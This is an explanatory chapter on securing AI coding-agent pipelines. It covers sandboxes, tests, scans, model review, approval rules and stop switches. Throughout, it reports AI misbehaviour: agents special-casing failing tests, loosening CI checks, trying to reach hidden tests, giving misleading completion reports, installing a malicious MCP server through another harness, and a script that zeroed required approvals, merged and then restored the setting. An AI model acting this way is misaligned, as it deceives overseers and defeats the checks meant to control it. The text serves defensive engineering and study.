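GitHub's containers protect agents that run in its pipeline. If a maintainer runs the fixing agent on a laptop, that laptop needs its own protection, as does every other contributor's machine. Gore (2026), in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, tested whether a team could provide this protection by building standard controls into the harness that everyone installs.

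Gore wrote 23 simple tests based on OWASP's list of agent risks. They check whether a control works at all, not how well it resists a skilled attacker. A pass counts as one point and a partial failure as half a point. Gore ran the tests on Claude Code and Codex with permissive settings, then added four controls: a filter for hostile content, a scanner for skills, a ban on deleting files from the command line, and a sandbox. Finally, Gore built SHarD, a version of the open-source harness Pi that installs three of these controls with one command.

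| Agent | Score without controls | Score with controls | Score with controls, without the content-filter tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 60.9% | 87.0% | 100% |
| Codex | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75% |
| Pi (with controls: SHarD) | 52.3% | 78.3% | 100% |

SHarD leaves out the content filter, which did not improve either commercial agent's score. The filter triggered in only one of the nine tests meant for it, and it flagged the skill scanner as an attack and stopped it from working. Gore tried several such tools and concluded that they weren't yet mature enough to build into a harness, which fits the earlier doubts about filters that classify text by its wording.

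The last column therefore covers 14 tests, and SHarD matched the best commercial agent on them. This is reasonable evidence that the three controls still work when they come with the harness, but not that they would stop a determined attacker. The scores also include some luck. In one test, SHarD's agent happened to find the skill scanner among its tools, then acted more cautiously and avoided a hostile instruction. It didn't do so again in similar tests.

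The controls also had drawbacks. Checking a skill took about two to eight minutes, compared with at most 30 seconds without the scanner. Codex has its own network proxy, which clashed with the sandbox's, so Gore had to run Codex without the sandbox's network limits. A team that supports several agents would have to test each combination.

Outside the sandbox's own tests, Gore asked an agent in the unprotected version of Pi to install a malicious MCP server. Pi doesn't support MCP servers, but instead of reporting this, the agent searched the computer, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there. A sandbox that confined the agent to the project folder would have prevented this, even though nobody had foreseen it.

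SHarD's ban on deleting files is easier to get around than the sandbox. The harness enforces the ban by comparing each shell command with a list, so it misses files that the agent deletes another way. The operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox, and neither the agent nor any program it starts can lift the restrictions during the session. The date library's maintainers could use a harness rule to catch ordinary mistakes, but they should keep anything they must not lose outside the folders that the sandbox lets the agent change.

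## Automatic checks on changes written by agents

A sandbox limits the damage the fixing agent can do while it works, but the pull request it produces may still contain a bad fix. In the date library, the pull request goes through tests, scans of the code and its dependencies, a search for secrets and a review by another model. Just before merging, a merge queue tests it together with other changes. These checks catch different faults, but a change that passes all of them can still be wrong.

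### What passing tests prove

The fixing agent corrects the month arithmetic and adds a test that checks that 31 January plus one month gives 28 February. The pipeline runs this test along with the older ones, which are good at catching side effects, such as a fix that breaks subtracting weeks. The new test is weaker evidence because the agent wrote it with the same understanding of the problem as the code, so if it forgot leap years in the code, it probably forgot them in the test too.

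*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on coding agents, describes a study by Chen and colleagues of the tests that agents write. The agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved. Many of these tests showed what the code did without checking it against what it should do, and asking for more tests did not significantly change the results. Meta got more value from generated tests by filtering them. In one evaluation on Instagram's code, 75% of the tests built correctly, 57% passed reliably and 25% covered code that no earlier test had reached.

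An agent can also write code that passes a test without doing what the test was meant to check. Ghosh (2026) measured this in *Truthgate* with programming tasks whose visible tests no correct solution could pass, so every pass was a cheat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 such tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180, and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120. The models changed their code to fit the failing test and left the tests themselves unchanged. In the date library, a mistaken test might expect 31 January plus one month to give 1 March. An agent could add a rule that returns 1 March for that date only, and every test would pass.

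Of the 55 cheats Ghosh examined in detail, 16 were in the first version the agent wrote, before it had run any tests. A limit on failed attempts would not have prevented those. Adding one sentence to the model's instructions worked much better. On the same 60 tasks, telling Sonnet that an AI reviewer would read the session reduced its cheats from 22 to 8, and telling it instead not to write special cases for tests reduced them to 1. The date library should include the sentence because it takes almost no effort to add, although it works only if the model follows it.

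How far a passing test can be trusted also depends on the model that wrote the code. Across 25 scenarios, the security company Gray Swan found that models gamed an evaluation at rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. A project that switches to a cheaper model may therefore need stronger tests, even if the new model writes code just as well.

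### Scans for weaknesses, packages and secrets

A static scanner reads code without running it and looks for known kinds of mistake, such as passing a user's text to a command shell. It can find weaknesses in code that no test reaches. It doesn't check whether the program does what it is meant to do, so it would pass a fix that gives the wrong date in leap years. Kwon's study of permission code, described earlier, found a similar gap.

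A dependency scanner compares the project's packages with lists of known vulnerabilities and malware. If the fixing agent adds an old helper package with a published flaw, the scanner should flag it. A malicious package that someone registered yesterday may not be on any list yet, so the waiting periods described earlier are still needed.

Secret detection looks for text in the format of a password, token or key. It is reliable for well-known formats and less so for others. Timing matters more for this scan than for the others, because a key in a public repository is exposed as soon as the agent pushes its branch, before anyone merges it. GitLab's *Harden your pipeline perimeter for the era of AI-assisted coding* (2026) describes a check that runs before the server accepts a push. If the check finds a credential, it rejects the push and reports the file, the line and the type of secret.

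Before a pull request is final, GitHub runs all three kinds of scan on changes from its own coding agent and, since 2026, on changes from other companies' agents. Bhati cites GitHub's report that these scans had prevented hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities in its own agent's work. GitHub is describing its own product, and a count of prevented problems doesn't show how many got through.

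A scanner is also a program with access to the runner, as the attack on Trivy showed. The date library's scanners should therefore run in a job that holds no secrets.

### Review by another model

A model can review a change for faults that have no fixed pattern, such as a forgotten leap year. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, measures how many real bugs such reviewers find. In a "lights-off" factory, agents write and review the code with little or no human supervision.

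The CRBugBench benchmark contains 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two large private repositories at one company. Each task is an old pull request that introduced a bug. People found about half of the open-source bugs during review and the rest after the merge. The agent receives the repository as it was at the time, along with the change, its title and its description, but isn't told that there is a bug. It lists its findings in order of severity, and three language models vote on whether any of them matches the known bug.

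The main measure is how often the bug appears among the agent's first five findings. Yang and colleagues compared ten models in the same harness, GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, with these results on the open-source tasks:

| Model | Found, of bugs that people caught before merging | Found, of bugs that people caught after merging | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.55–3.38 |
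| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | $1.54–1.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.50–2.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.51–0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 47.8% | $1.86–2.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.7% | 45.2% | $1.18–1.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.8% | 45.4% | $1.27–1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $0.99–1.44 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | $0.12–0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | $0.21–0.26 |

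The best result, averaged over both groups, rose from 47.7% with Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 71.9% with Opus 5 in July. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since then, so current reviewers may well do better.

Results dropped by up to 25.5% on the private repositories. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, of the project or of how the program behaved when it ran. This difference explains about a fifth of the gap in results. The open-source code may also have been in the models' training data, while the private code was not.

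The models failed mostly at diagnosis. The six strongest opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Across all the models, agents spent only about 8% of their turns running code. In a task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because of claims in a code comment and the pull request description that it worked. A reviewer that accepts such claims is a poor defence against an agent that writes confident descriptions.

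Large changes and changes that mixed code, tests and settings were harder to review. Reviewers' odds of finding a bug were about half as high in pull requests that fixed another bug, after adjusting for size and other factors. Yang and colleagues suggest that reviewers concentrate on whether the fix works and pay less attention to what else it breaks. The correction to the date library is a change of this kind.

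The benchmark counts known bugs and doesn't measure false alarms, which use up maintainers' time. Its bugs come from a project's ordinary history, so the rates don't show how well a model would do against a change that someone wrote to deceive it. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. That figure follows from the benchmark's design, because people had already caught half the bugs and the calculation adds those the agent caught from the other half. It doesn't predict how many bugs a particular maintainer would find.

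Ghosh's results suggest that a reviewer can work well even when it uses the same model as the author, though it may share the author's blind spots. A separate instance of Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the records of all 55 cheats, most of them by the same model, and caught every one. Fixed rules that looked for suspicious actions caught 27. However, the cheats were easy to recognise once a model looked for them. A shared misunderstanding of how months work would be harder to catch.

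Yang and colleagues conclude that their evidence supports dropping human review only for narrow changes with minor consequences. For important changes, they would use review agents to widen coverage and leave the final decision to an accountable person. They also advise each team to test its reviewer on its own past bugs, since results on public projects may not apply to the team's code. In the date library, a spelling fix in the documentation could merge without human review, but the month-end fix would need a person's approval because even a three-line change affects every program that relies on the calculation.

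### Changes that fail only together

Two changes can each pass every check and still break the software when combined. Suppose one agent renames the function that finds the last day of a month, while another adds a call to it under the old name. Each branch works alone, but once both have merged, the main code calls a function that no longer exists under that name.

A merge queue catches changes that pass their tests separately but fail them when combined. It applies each approved change on top of the latest main code and any changes ahead of it in the queue, then runs the tests again. If they fail, the change goes back to its author. Retesting matters more when agents write the code, because the main code may change many times between a pull request's first test and its merge. But the queue runs the same tests as before, so it won't catch mistakes that those tests don't cover.

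### Two working factories at Socket

Jiang and Lysenko's study of the company Socket, cited earlier for its figures on who edits the pipeline, gives the fullest account of these checks in operation. They wanted to know how much machinery a software factory needs. They hypothesize that two things are enough to coordinate work that fits in one pull request: agents that run on a schedule with standing goals, and a shared board, such as GitHub, where the agents leave issues, changes and reviews for each other. The design also always requires a separate layer of approval rules and a stop switch.

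They observed two factories that Socket had built by hand. The first follows the two-part design and maintains a command-line tool that patches vulnerable dependencies. The second assigns work through a shared database and maintains an internal system that tests security patches.

| | Command-line tool | Patch-testing system |
|---|---|---|
| Period observed | 15 days, plus two more to look for wrong fixes | 17 days |
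| Agents | About 30, each with its own schedule | Five roles, including a fixer, a verifier and a judge |
| Work completed | 450 of 704 new issues closed as fixed | 21 of 134 types of defect resolved |
| Model cost | About $17 per merged change, from one day's figures | About $41 per merged fix |
| Fixes that didn't hold | At least 25 of 450 (5.6%) | 3 of 14 that were run again (21%) |

In the first factory, merged changes rose from 2.2 a day to about 35, with a peak of 115 on the ninth day. Half of the fixed issues were closed within 46 hours. Open issues climbed to 323 as agents found bugs, then fell to about 140 and levelled off.

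Socket added a merge queue on the seventh day. It rejected 29 failing changes by agents and delayed the others by a median of 26 minutes, while the number of daily merges doubled. That delay is small compared with the benefit of keeping the broken changes out of the main code.

The 25 wrong fixes passed all the checks and human review. One reviewer approved 502 changes without asking for any corrections. Seventeen of the wrong fixes broke another case of the same problem. In the date library, for example, such a fix might correct 31 January but break 31 March. The other eight left part of the problem unsolved. Nobody reopened any of the 25 issues, so a manager who counted mistakes by reopened issues would have found none.

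Agents assigned to hunt for bugs found most of the wrong fixes, and 22 were reported within a day of the merge. The factory released its software only twice during the study, and fixes waited a median of 3.9 days to reach users. This gave the agents time to correct 14 of the wrong fixes before release. Seven went out uncorrected, including four that nobody had yet reported. A short wait between merging and releasing worked as a further check, but it also delayed the good fixes.

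The study has serious limits. Both factories belong to one organisation, and Jiang and Lysenko watched each for less than three weeks. Socket introduced the agents gradually over the first 11 days and changed their instructions 16 times, so the study can't show that the design alone caused the rise in merges. The count of wrong fixes includes only those someone found. In the second factory, people amended 7 of the 21 fixes, and operators stopped the agents on day 16. Jiang and Lysenko have also written a prompt meant to set up such a factory in one session but haven't yet evaluated it.

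### An evaluator that agents cannot edit

As described earlier, the agents in the first factory filed nearly all the new issues and wrote most of the changes to the CI workflows, including seven that loosened checks. They were therefore supplying much of their own work and altering the process that judged it. Jiang and Lysenko express the problem in this way. Let P be the product, B the list of open work and E the set of checks at time t. Measured progress is then

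R̂ₜ = Eₜ(Pₜ, Bₜ)

An agent's action a can raise this number by improving the product. It can also raise it by adding easy issues to B and closing them, or by merging a bad fix before anyone discovers the fault. And an action can change the checks themselves:

Eₜ₊₁ = G(Eₜ, aₜ)

G is the process a project uses to accept changes to its checks. If an agent removes a slow test, the next change passes more easily and measured progress goes up, even though the software is no better.

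None of this requires an intent to cheat. Jiang and Lysenko didn't test whether the looser checks caused any of the wrong fixes. They propose measuring progress with a separate evaluator, E*, that agents can't edit and that would count only correct changes that reach users. Of the first factory's 450 fixes, 425 were released, and 7 of those were known to be wrong, so E* would count at most 418.

The same principle applies to a single pull request. If the agent that writes a fix can also edit the checks, passing them proves little. A pipeline can prevent the agent from editing them in several ways.

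#### Protected files

The simplest measure is to reject any changes the fixing agent makes to workflow files, for example by using GitHub's list of protected files. The list should also cover anything the checks load, such as test settings and the scripts that start the tests. Otherwise an agent could turn off tests without changing the workflow file.

A project can't block edits to its test files in the same way. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes an experiment in which four coding agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, as their tasks required. A ban would have blocked nearly all of that work. The experiment instead screened for assertions removed by an agent, markers that skip a test, and changes that passed the agent's own tests but failed the original ones. It found no skip markers and no changes that passed only the agent's tests.

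That last comparison is easy to use as a gate. The date library's pipeline can take the old tests from the main code, where the agent can't change them, and run them against the new code. It can then run the agent's new tests separately. If a fix legitimately changes what an old test should expect, the old test fails and a maintainer has to decide.

A project can also verify that its checks are unchanged. *Recursive Code Evolution for Task-Oriented Semantic Communications* (2026) describes a system in which agents repeatedly rewrite software for sending data over a noisy channel. The system hashes the evaluator, the test data and the budget limits before each round and again after the agents submit their proposals. Its designers also wrote a deliberate cheat and confirmed that their tests caught it. Similarly, the maintainers of the date library could submit a pull request that removes a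 test to see whether their gate blocks it.

*CoHARL* (2026) describes a system that lets a model rewrite the harness around a coding agent. In one search, all six of the model's proposals were attempts to restore access to hidden tests, and a gate rejected them all. Six proposals from one search can't establish how common this behaviour is, as the paper warns, but they show why a gate should examine changes to the harness as well as to the product.

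#### Central policy

Anyone who controls a repository's settings can weaken the protections set there, so a company can set the rules at a higher level. GitLab lets an administrator set policies for a whole group of projects, which add code, dependency and secret scans to every pipeline that targets production. A project's developers can't skip these jobs, and a separate policy runs them even if the project defines its own pipeline. Other policies set the minimum number of approvals.

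This stops an agent with full rights in one project from removing a scan there. It doesn't help if the agent holds an administrator's token for the group. Central policy is also better suited to general checks than to specific ones. An administrator can require a scan for secrets in a thousand projects, but only the date library's maintainers know how it should handle the end of February. GitLab is describing its own paid product and gives no measurements of how well the policies work.

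#### Hidden tests

An agent can't write special cases for a test it has never seen. For example, if maintainers test the fix for a date bug on a private set of dates, including 29 February and 31 March, a fix that handles only the date in the bug report will probably fail.

Hidden tests have to be inaccessible to the agent. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent asked to fix a connection problem in Ansible, a tool for managing servers. The correct solution and the hidden tests were both in the agent's container. The agent found them, ran the tests and submitted the solution it had found. The paper recommends running hidden tests in a separate environment that the agent can't read. Ghosh did this by stopping the agent's container, copying out its files and testing the copy in new containers.

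The fixing agent can also work out much of the hidden test set if it can submit a hundred versions and learn each time which dates failed. The system for noisy channels never gives agents their hidden scores, but then an honest agent can't correct a fault it doesn't know about. A maintainer could describe the failure in general terms, then move that test to the public set and write a new hidden one. An open-source project would have to keep its hidden tests in a private repository, which makes it harder for outside contributors to understand why their changes were refused.

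No one has yet tested whether hidden tests reduce wrong fixes in a working factory. Jiang and Lysenko plan to randomly assign pull requests either to the usual checks or to hidden tests that run before merging. Agents that don't know which group a change belongs to would look for wrong fixes over the following 14 days. The experiment needs more than 800 fixes in each group to detect a drop by half from the current rate of 5.6%. At the factory's pace late in the study, that would take about three months.

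### Why an agent's own report is not evidence

When the fixing agent finishes, it usually writes that the bug is fixed and the tests pass. This message comes from the same process as the code, and either claim may be wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on 1,750 runs in which four models attempted 50 tasks. One model submitted its work in all of its runs, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

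An agent's report can mislead without containing a false statement. In one run in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, an agent reported that its work was finished and its one test passed, but none of the three hidden tests passed. In another run, the agent began its message by saying that both functions were in place, and mentioned only later that its own tests were failing because a package was missing.

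In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than the older GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, although they performed about the same on most other alignment tests (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The finding comes from two tests, according to Clubic's *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex*. In one example, the file that the model was supposed to edit was missing. OpenAI reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

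Other OpenAI models have had related problems. OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, partly because the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had and hadn't done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Inc. Russia reports that on some safety research tasks, GPT-6 Astra cited obstacles that didn't exist and did worse work without explaining why. A pipeline that accepted a model's false claim of an obstacle would record an unfinished task as impossible.

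Training can make agents more likely to fabricate claims of completion when it rewards them for appearing to finish. In an early pilot for *CoHARL*, part of the reward came from a judge, and the share of runs with such claims rose from 31% to 78% within ten training steps. The final version used test results instead of the judge.

It is still worth asking agents to report on their changes. In Ghosh's experiment, Sonnet and Opus cheated 52 times and never mentioned the special cases while they worked. When Ghosh asked the models for a final report on what they had changed and what the user should know, they disclosed the special case in all 55 cheats, including three by Haiku. The date library's harness should request the same report after every task and attach it to the pull request, where it may alert the maintainer to a problem.

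The decision to merge should depend on results that the agent didn't produce. In Jarmak's scheme, an agent can report that an attempt is ready for checking, but the work counts as complete only when independent evidence confirms it. Each result applies to one exact version of the code, so the pipeline has to rerun the tests if the fixing agent changes even one line after they pass. Signed build records can link the results and that version to the released package.

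## Human approval and what it covers

Automatic checks can show that the month-end fix passes the old tests and contains no known vulnerability. A person still has to decide whether the date library should behave that way and whether the evidence is good enough to ship the fix. The maintainers can make only so many careful decisions a day, so they have to choose which changes to consider closely.

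### Five places to decide

| Decision | What the person can see | Load | Cost of a wrong approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The files to change, the order of work and the proposed tests, but no code | One short document per task | Wasted work, which the merge review can still catch |
| Tool call | One command or edit, with little context | Possibly dozens per session | From nothing to deleted files or a leaked secret |
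| Merge | The code, test results and review comments | One per pull request | A fault in the main code, which can still be fixed before release |
| Change to the pipeline's rules | The new workflow file or setting, but not its effect on later changes | Fewer than merges | Weaker checks on every later change |
| Release | The version number, the list of changes and a trial build | Rare | A fault on every user's machine |

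Socket's first factory gives an idea of how much people might have to approve. In 15 days, it had 541 merges, 58 pull requests that changed CI workflows and two releases, according to Jiang and Lysenko.

Approving a plan takes little effort because any changes are made to a document, not to code. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* recommends a mode in which the agent can't edit files until an engineer accepts its plan. If the plan for the date bug said "return 28 February when the input is 31 January", a maintainer could spot the mistake in seconds. The finished code may differ from the plan, though, so the merge still needs its own approval.

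Tool calls are the worst place for routine approval. Anthropic points out that a prompt during the build makes every parallel session wait for the same person. Fixed rules can decide most of these cases. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) also cites reports of prompts that showed the user one action while the agent carried out another.

A person approving a release can judge its visible behaviour. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) found that a trial environment worked well for observable behaviour, while the clearest failures were in backups, monitoring and automated recovery. For example, a maintainer can type 31 January into a trial build of version 4.2.1 and check the answer, but this test doesn't show whether the build used the right files.

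### What 502 approvals can show

The Socket reviewer who approved 502 pull requests without requesting a change averaged about 33 approvals a day. Jiang and Lysenko see this record as a reason to doubt that the review was effective.

An approval rate can't settle the question by itself. Let b be the share of changes that contain a fault and c the share of those faults that the reviewer catches. If the reviewer objects only to real faults, the share of changes that draw an objection is

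objections = b × c

Zero objections could mean that the agents made no mistakes or that the reviewer caught none. At Socket, at least 5.6% of fixes turned out to be wrong, so the agents did make mistakes. If 5.6% of the 502 changes were faulty, a reviewer who caught half of the faulty ones would have objected about 14 times. However, some of the faults may not have been visible in the code under review.

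More objections wouldn't prove that review works either, since they might all be about style. Measuring c requires changes with known faults. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Anthropic's security team plants malicious changes to test new AI reviewers. A project could test its human reviewers the same way.

An approval may not show that a person reviewed the change. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied the records of Bashi AI, a financial software startup where Manji is the technical lead. From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main code, excluding those by a dependency bot, had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an agent session using Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which were which.

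Public projects show a similar uncertainty. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found no review comments on 50.2% of agents' pull requests, compared with 37.9% of people's. When people examined an agent's work, most often the only person to do so was the one who had started the agent. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), agents alone reviewed 57.63% of the agent pull requests that had any review, and people alone reviewed 8.08%. Maintainers can read code without commenting, so these figures probably understate human attention.

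Reviews of agents' code also take longer once people engage with it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

Bashi AI's two engineers both said their reviews were useful when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values, and added little when they only read the code. For the month-end fix, a maintainer would do better to test 29 February than to reread the three changed lines.

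### How maintainers treat security changes

In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents in popular GitHub repositories. They searched the titles and descriptions for security terms, checked the 2,598 matches by hand and kept 1,293 whose main purpose was security. Among closed pull requests, maintainers merged 61.5% of the security ones and 77.3% of the rest. The median time from opening to closing was 3.92 hours for security pull requests and 0.11 hours (under seven minutes) for the others.

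It looks as if maintainers are much more careful with security, but most of the difference in acceptance disappears among pull requests of similar size, measured by the length of the description:

| Description | Security changes merged | Other changes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |
| All | 61.5% | 77.3% |

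Three quarters of the security changes were in the longest group. The mix of agents also distorts the times. OpenAI's Codex wrote about two thirds of all the pull requests but only about a fifth of the security ones, and half of its other pull requests closed in little more than a minute. The gap is smaller within a single agent. Copilot's security changes took a median of 18.3 hours, while its other changes took 12.9 hours. Some extra caution remains, since security changes also drew more than twice as many comments on average.

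Maintainers rejected 435 of the 1,130 closed security changes. Rejected changes had longer titles and altered more lines, while a security term in the title made little difference. These correlations are weak, and they don't establish why maintainers rejected the changes, because Siddiq and colleagues did not ask them. The study's best model for predicting rejection was right 71% of the time, compared with about 62% for always guessing "merged".

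People's security changes in the same repositories were merged more often (79.2%), but that comparison doesn't account for the size of the changes. The data also ends in the third quarter of 2025, so it describes older agents. The lesson for the date library is to keep the fixing agent's pull requests small.

### Risk tiers

A project can require less human review where mistakes would do little harm. Clinton describes this approach at Anthropic, where agents write about 80% of merged code. People must approve every change to some codebases. In others, agents can approve changes but must log their reasons, and people later review a sample weighted towards riskier changes. Clinton also cites the software company Intercom, which approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. Its deployments doubled while downtime from breaking changes fell by 35%, though other improvements may have contributed.

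GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that an AI reviewer's approval can count towards the number of approvals a repository requires. The feature is off by default, administrators can restrict it to certain file paths, and a new commit cancels the approval.

The date library could use this rule:

| Change | Human approvals | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
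| Documentation | 0 | All checks pass; a maintainer later reads a random sample |
| Library code and tests | 1 | The approver did not request the change |
| Workflow files, agents' instructions, package list, this rule | 2 | Only people can change the settings that enforce the rule |
| Release | 2 | Both approve the same commit and version number |

If a pull request touches several kinds of file, the strictest requirement applies:

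approvals needed = the highest number required for any changed file

A pull request that corrects a spelling mistake and edits a workflow file therefore needs two people to approve it. The pipeline should work out the number of approvers from the file paths, because an agent could describe a risky change as documentation. The path rules should treat agents' instructions separately from the user guide. Both are often Markdown files, but a change to the instructions affects everything the agents do afterwards. A project with only two maintainers may need an outside reviewer for changes in the higher tiers.

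### What an approval must be bound to

If the fixing agent adds a commit after the maintainer approves, the approval no longer covers the code that will merge. At Bashi AI, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests because the code had changed. For each merge, Manji tests whether someone other than the author approved the exact final commit and whether the required check passed on that commit before the merge.

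GitHub did this only on the branches the company had protected. On unprotected branches, an agent merged seven linked pull requests in 58 seconds. Six of them had approvals for earlier versions, and their checks had not yet started. The combined change then got a new approval and a passing check before it reached the protected main branch.

A pull request can also merge before a reviewer's condition for approving it is met. One engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that a fix would follow, and both merged without the fix because GitHub had recorded ordinary approvals. A reviewer with a condition should request changes instead.

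Agents must also be unable to change approval requirements or use an approver's account. One script at Bashi AI set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Every such change that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session. Manji proposes that only people be able to change these settings, and that a required approval come from a list of people whose accounts no agent can use.

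### When the approved file stays the same

Binding an approval to a commit works for a merge, but some approvals are meant to last. Suppose the maintainers give standing approval to a workflow that uploads a preview build to a test registry every night. The workflow file runs a build script that reads the registry's address from a settings file. If an agent changes that address to the public registry's, the workflow file doesn't change, so a check on that file alone would allow the upload.

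Hossen calls the files that a run is configured to read its authority set. For a task t in a repository R, this set is A(R, t). If an approval covers the set of files S, it has authority-set integrity when

S ⊇ A(R, t)

The approval is also exact when the two sets are equal, so that unrelated edits don't cancel it. For the nightly build, the method works as follows:

1. Start with the workflow file and follow its references to the build script, the settings file and anything else in the repository that they use.
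2. Confirm the list against a source that the agent doesn't control, such as the build tool's record of its inputs or a reviewed list in the repository.
3. Have the checking program, not the agent, compute a hash of each file and combine the paths and hashes into a single hash. If a tool loads a whole folder, include the names of all its files so that an added file changes the result.
4. Store the combined hash with the approval.
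5. Recompute it just before each run, and refuse the run if it differs.
6. Run the same copy of the files that the program checked.

To see how often the problem could arise, Hossen examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories. Of these, 542 changed a file in the authority set, and 296 of the 542 (54.6%) did not change the approved file. These were ordinary edits with no attacker involved. One repository contributed 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. Hossen chose repositories whose workflows depend on other files, so the figure doesn't describe repositories in general.

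A standing approval bound to the authority set would need renewal on about one commit in ten, which seems reasonable. An approval bound to a whole commit would lapse at the next commit. In tests on local copies, the method blocked edits that a check on the approved file alone accepted, including one that lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero.

Listing the files that an approval covers is harder than hashing them. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to produce approval records for four tasks. The hash was correct in 61 of 62 records, and 59 covered every required file. But in 16 attempts at one cloud deployment, the agents chose five different sets of files, and two of those records left out all 42 files that described the infrastructure. Because agents can leave out files in this way, step 2 needs an independent source.

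The method covers only files in the repository. A change to an outside package, runner image or cloud setting would pass unless another control caught it. For a single release such as version 4.2.1, the maintainers should simply approve one commit and build from it, as Hossen recommends wherever possible.

### Whether people should keep merge authority

Osmani (2026) argues in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* that a person must own whatever ships, even if nobody reads every line. Osmani once merged an agent-written feature because its tests passed, and a few days later could not explain how it worked. A maintainer in that position can't easily repair the code or guide the next agent. For software that users install, Jiang and Lysenko require human approval by default, along with passing checks and an independent review of the latest commit.

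In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) proposes ending mandatory human review for most changes. Monperrus argues that reviewers tend to approve agents' code if it looks correct, and that the review queue grows as agents write more. Independent agents would approve routine work, and people would decide on high-risk changes, new designs and code for which someone is legally accountable. Shrivu wants a more gradual change, in which each review improves the factory until the stage under review no longer needs a person.

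Socket's 502 approvals support Monperrus's complaint about human review more than they support the proposed replacement, because the wrong fixes had also passed the automatic checks. Even the best model in the benchmark described earlier missed more than a quarter of the known bugs. Monperrus suggests requiring several different models to agree, which would help only if they miss different faults. The paper reports no new experiment on this.

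Monperrus would still have people review risky changes, so the disagreement is mostly about routine ones, and a project can collect its own evidence on those. According to Clinton, until a new AI reviewer at Anthropic has earned trust, it only posts comments for people to approve. The date library could do the same and record every fault that a maintainer catches but the AI reviewer misses.

An AI reviewer would need a fairly long record before its approval could replace human review. If maintainers carefully check 100 randomly chosen changes that it approved and find no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 changes with no faults. A 1% fault rate may be acceptable for documentation, but it is too high to justify ending human review of date arithmetic that other programs depend on.

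## Where halting controls sit in the pipeline

Rejecting a bad fix stops one pull request, but the agent that wrote it keeps running and may open another a minute later. If the agent itself has gone wrong, maintainers need a way to stop it or to close the part of the pipeline its changes pass through.

A gate holds one change until it meets a stated condition. A halting control stops an agent, a group of agents or a whole pipeline stage. It is called a stop switch if a person operates it, and a circuit breaker if it trips automatically when a measurement passes a limit. The same component can be both a gate and a halting control. For example, a merge queue acts as a gate when it sends one failing change back to its author, and as a halting control when a maintainer pauses the whole queue.

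Stopping work on a single request is routine. For each stage, Shrivu counts "off-ramps", which are requests that leave the automated process and go back to human developers. But ten off-ramps in a row at the same stage would be a good reason to stop that stage.

### Seven places to stop

TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* compares halting controls to the red emergency-stop button beside a factory machine. That button stops the whole machine, but a software pipeline runs across several services, so stopping one can leave the others running. The main options for the date library are listed below. Their speeds are estimates based on how each part works, not measurements.

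| Position | What stops | What continues | Who can operate it | Speed | What may be left half done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers and schedules | New agent runs | Runs already under way; merges; releases | Maintainers; a breaker on the number of runs | Immediate for new runs | Very little, but unanswered issues pile up |
| The agent's process | One agent and the programs in its container | Sub-agents elsewhere; workflows that its pushes started | Whoever controls the runner; a time limit | Seconds | An unfinished fix; a branch with no pull request |
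| Model and network access | The agent's next decision; its outside connections | Commands already running on the machine | Whoever runs the model proxy and firewall; a spending limit | At the next request | Local edits; a request sent with no reply received |
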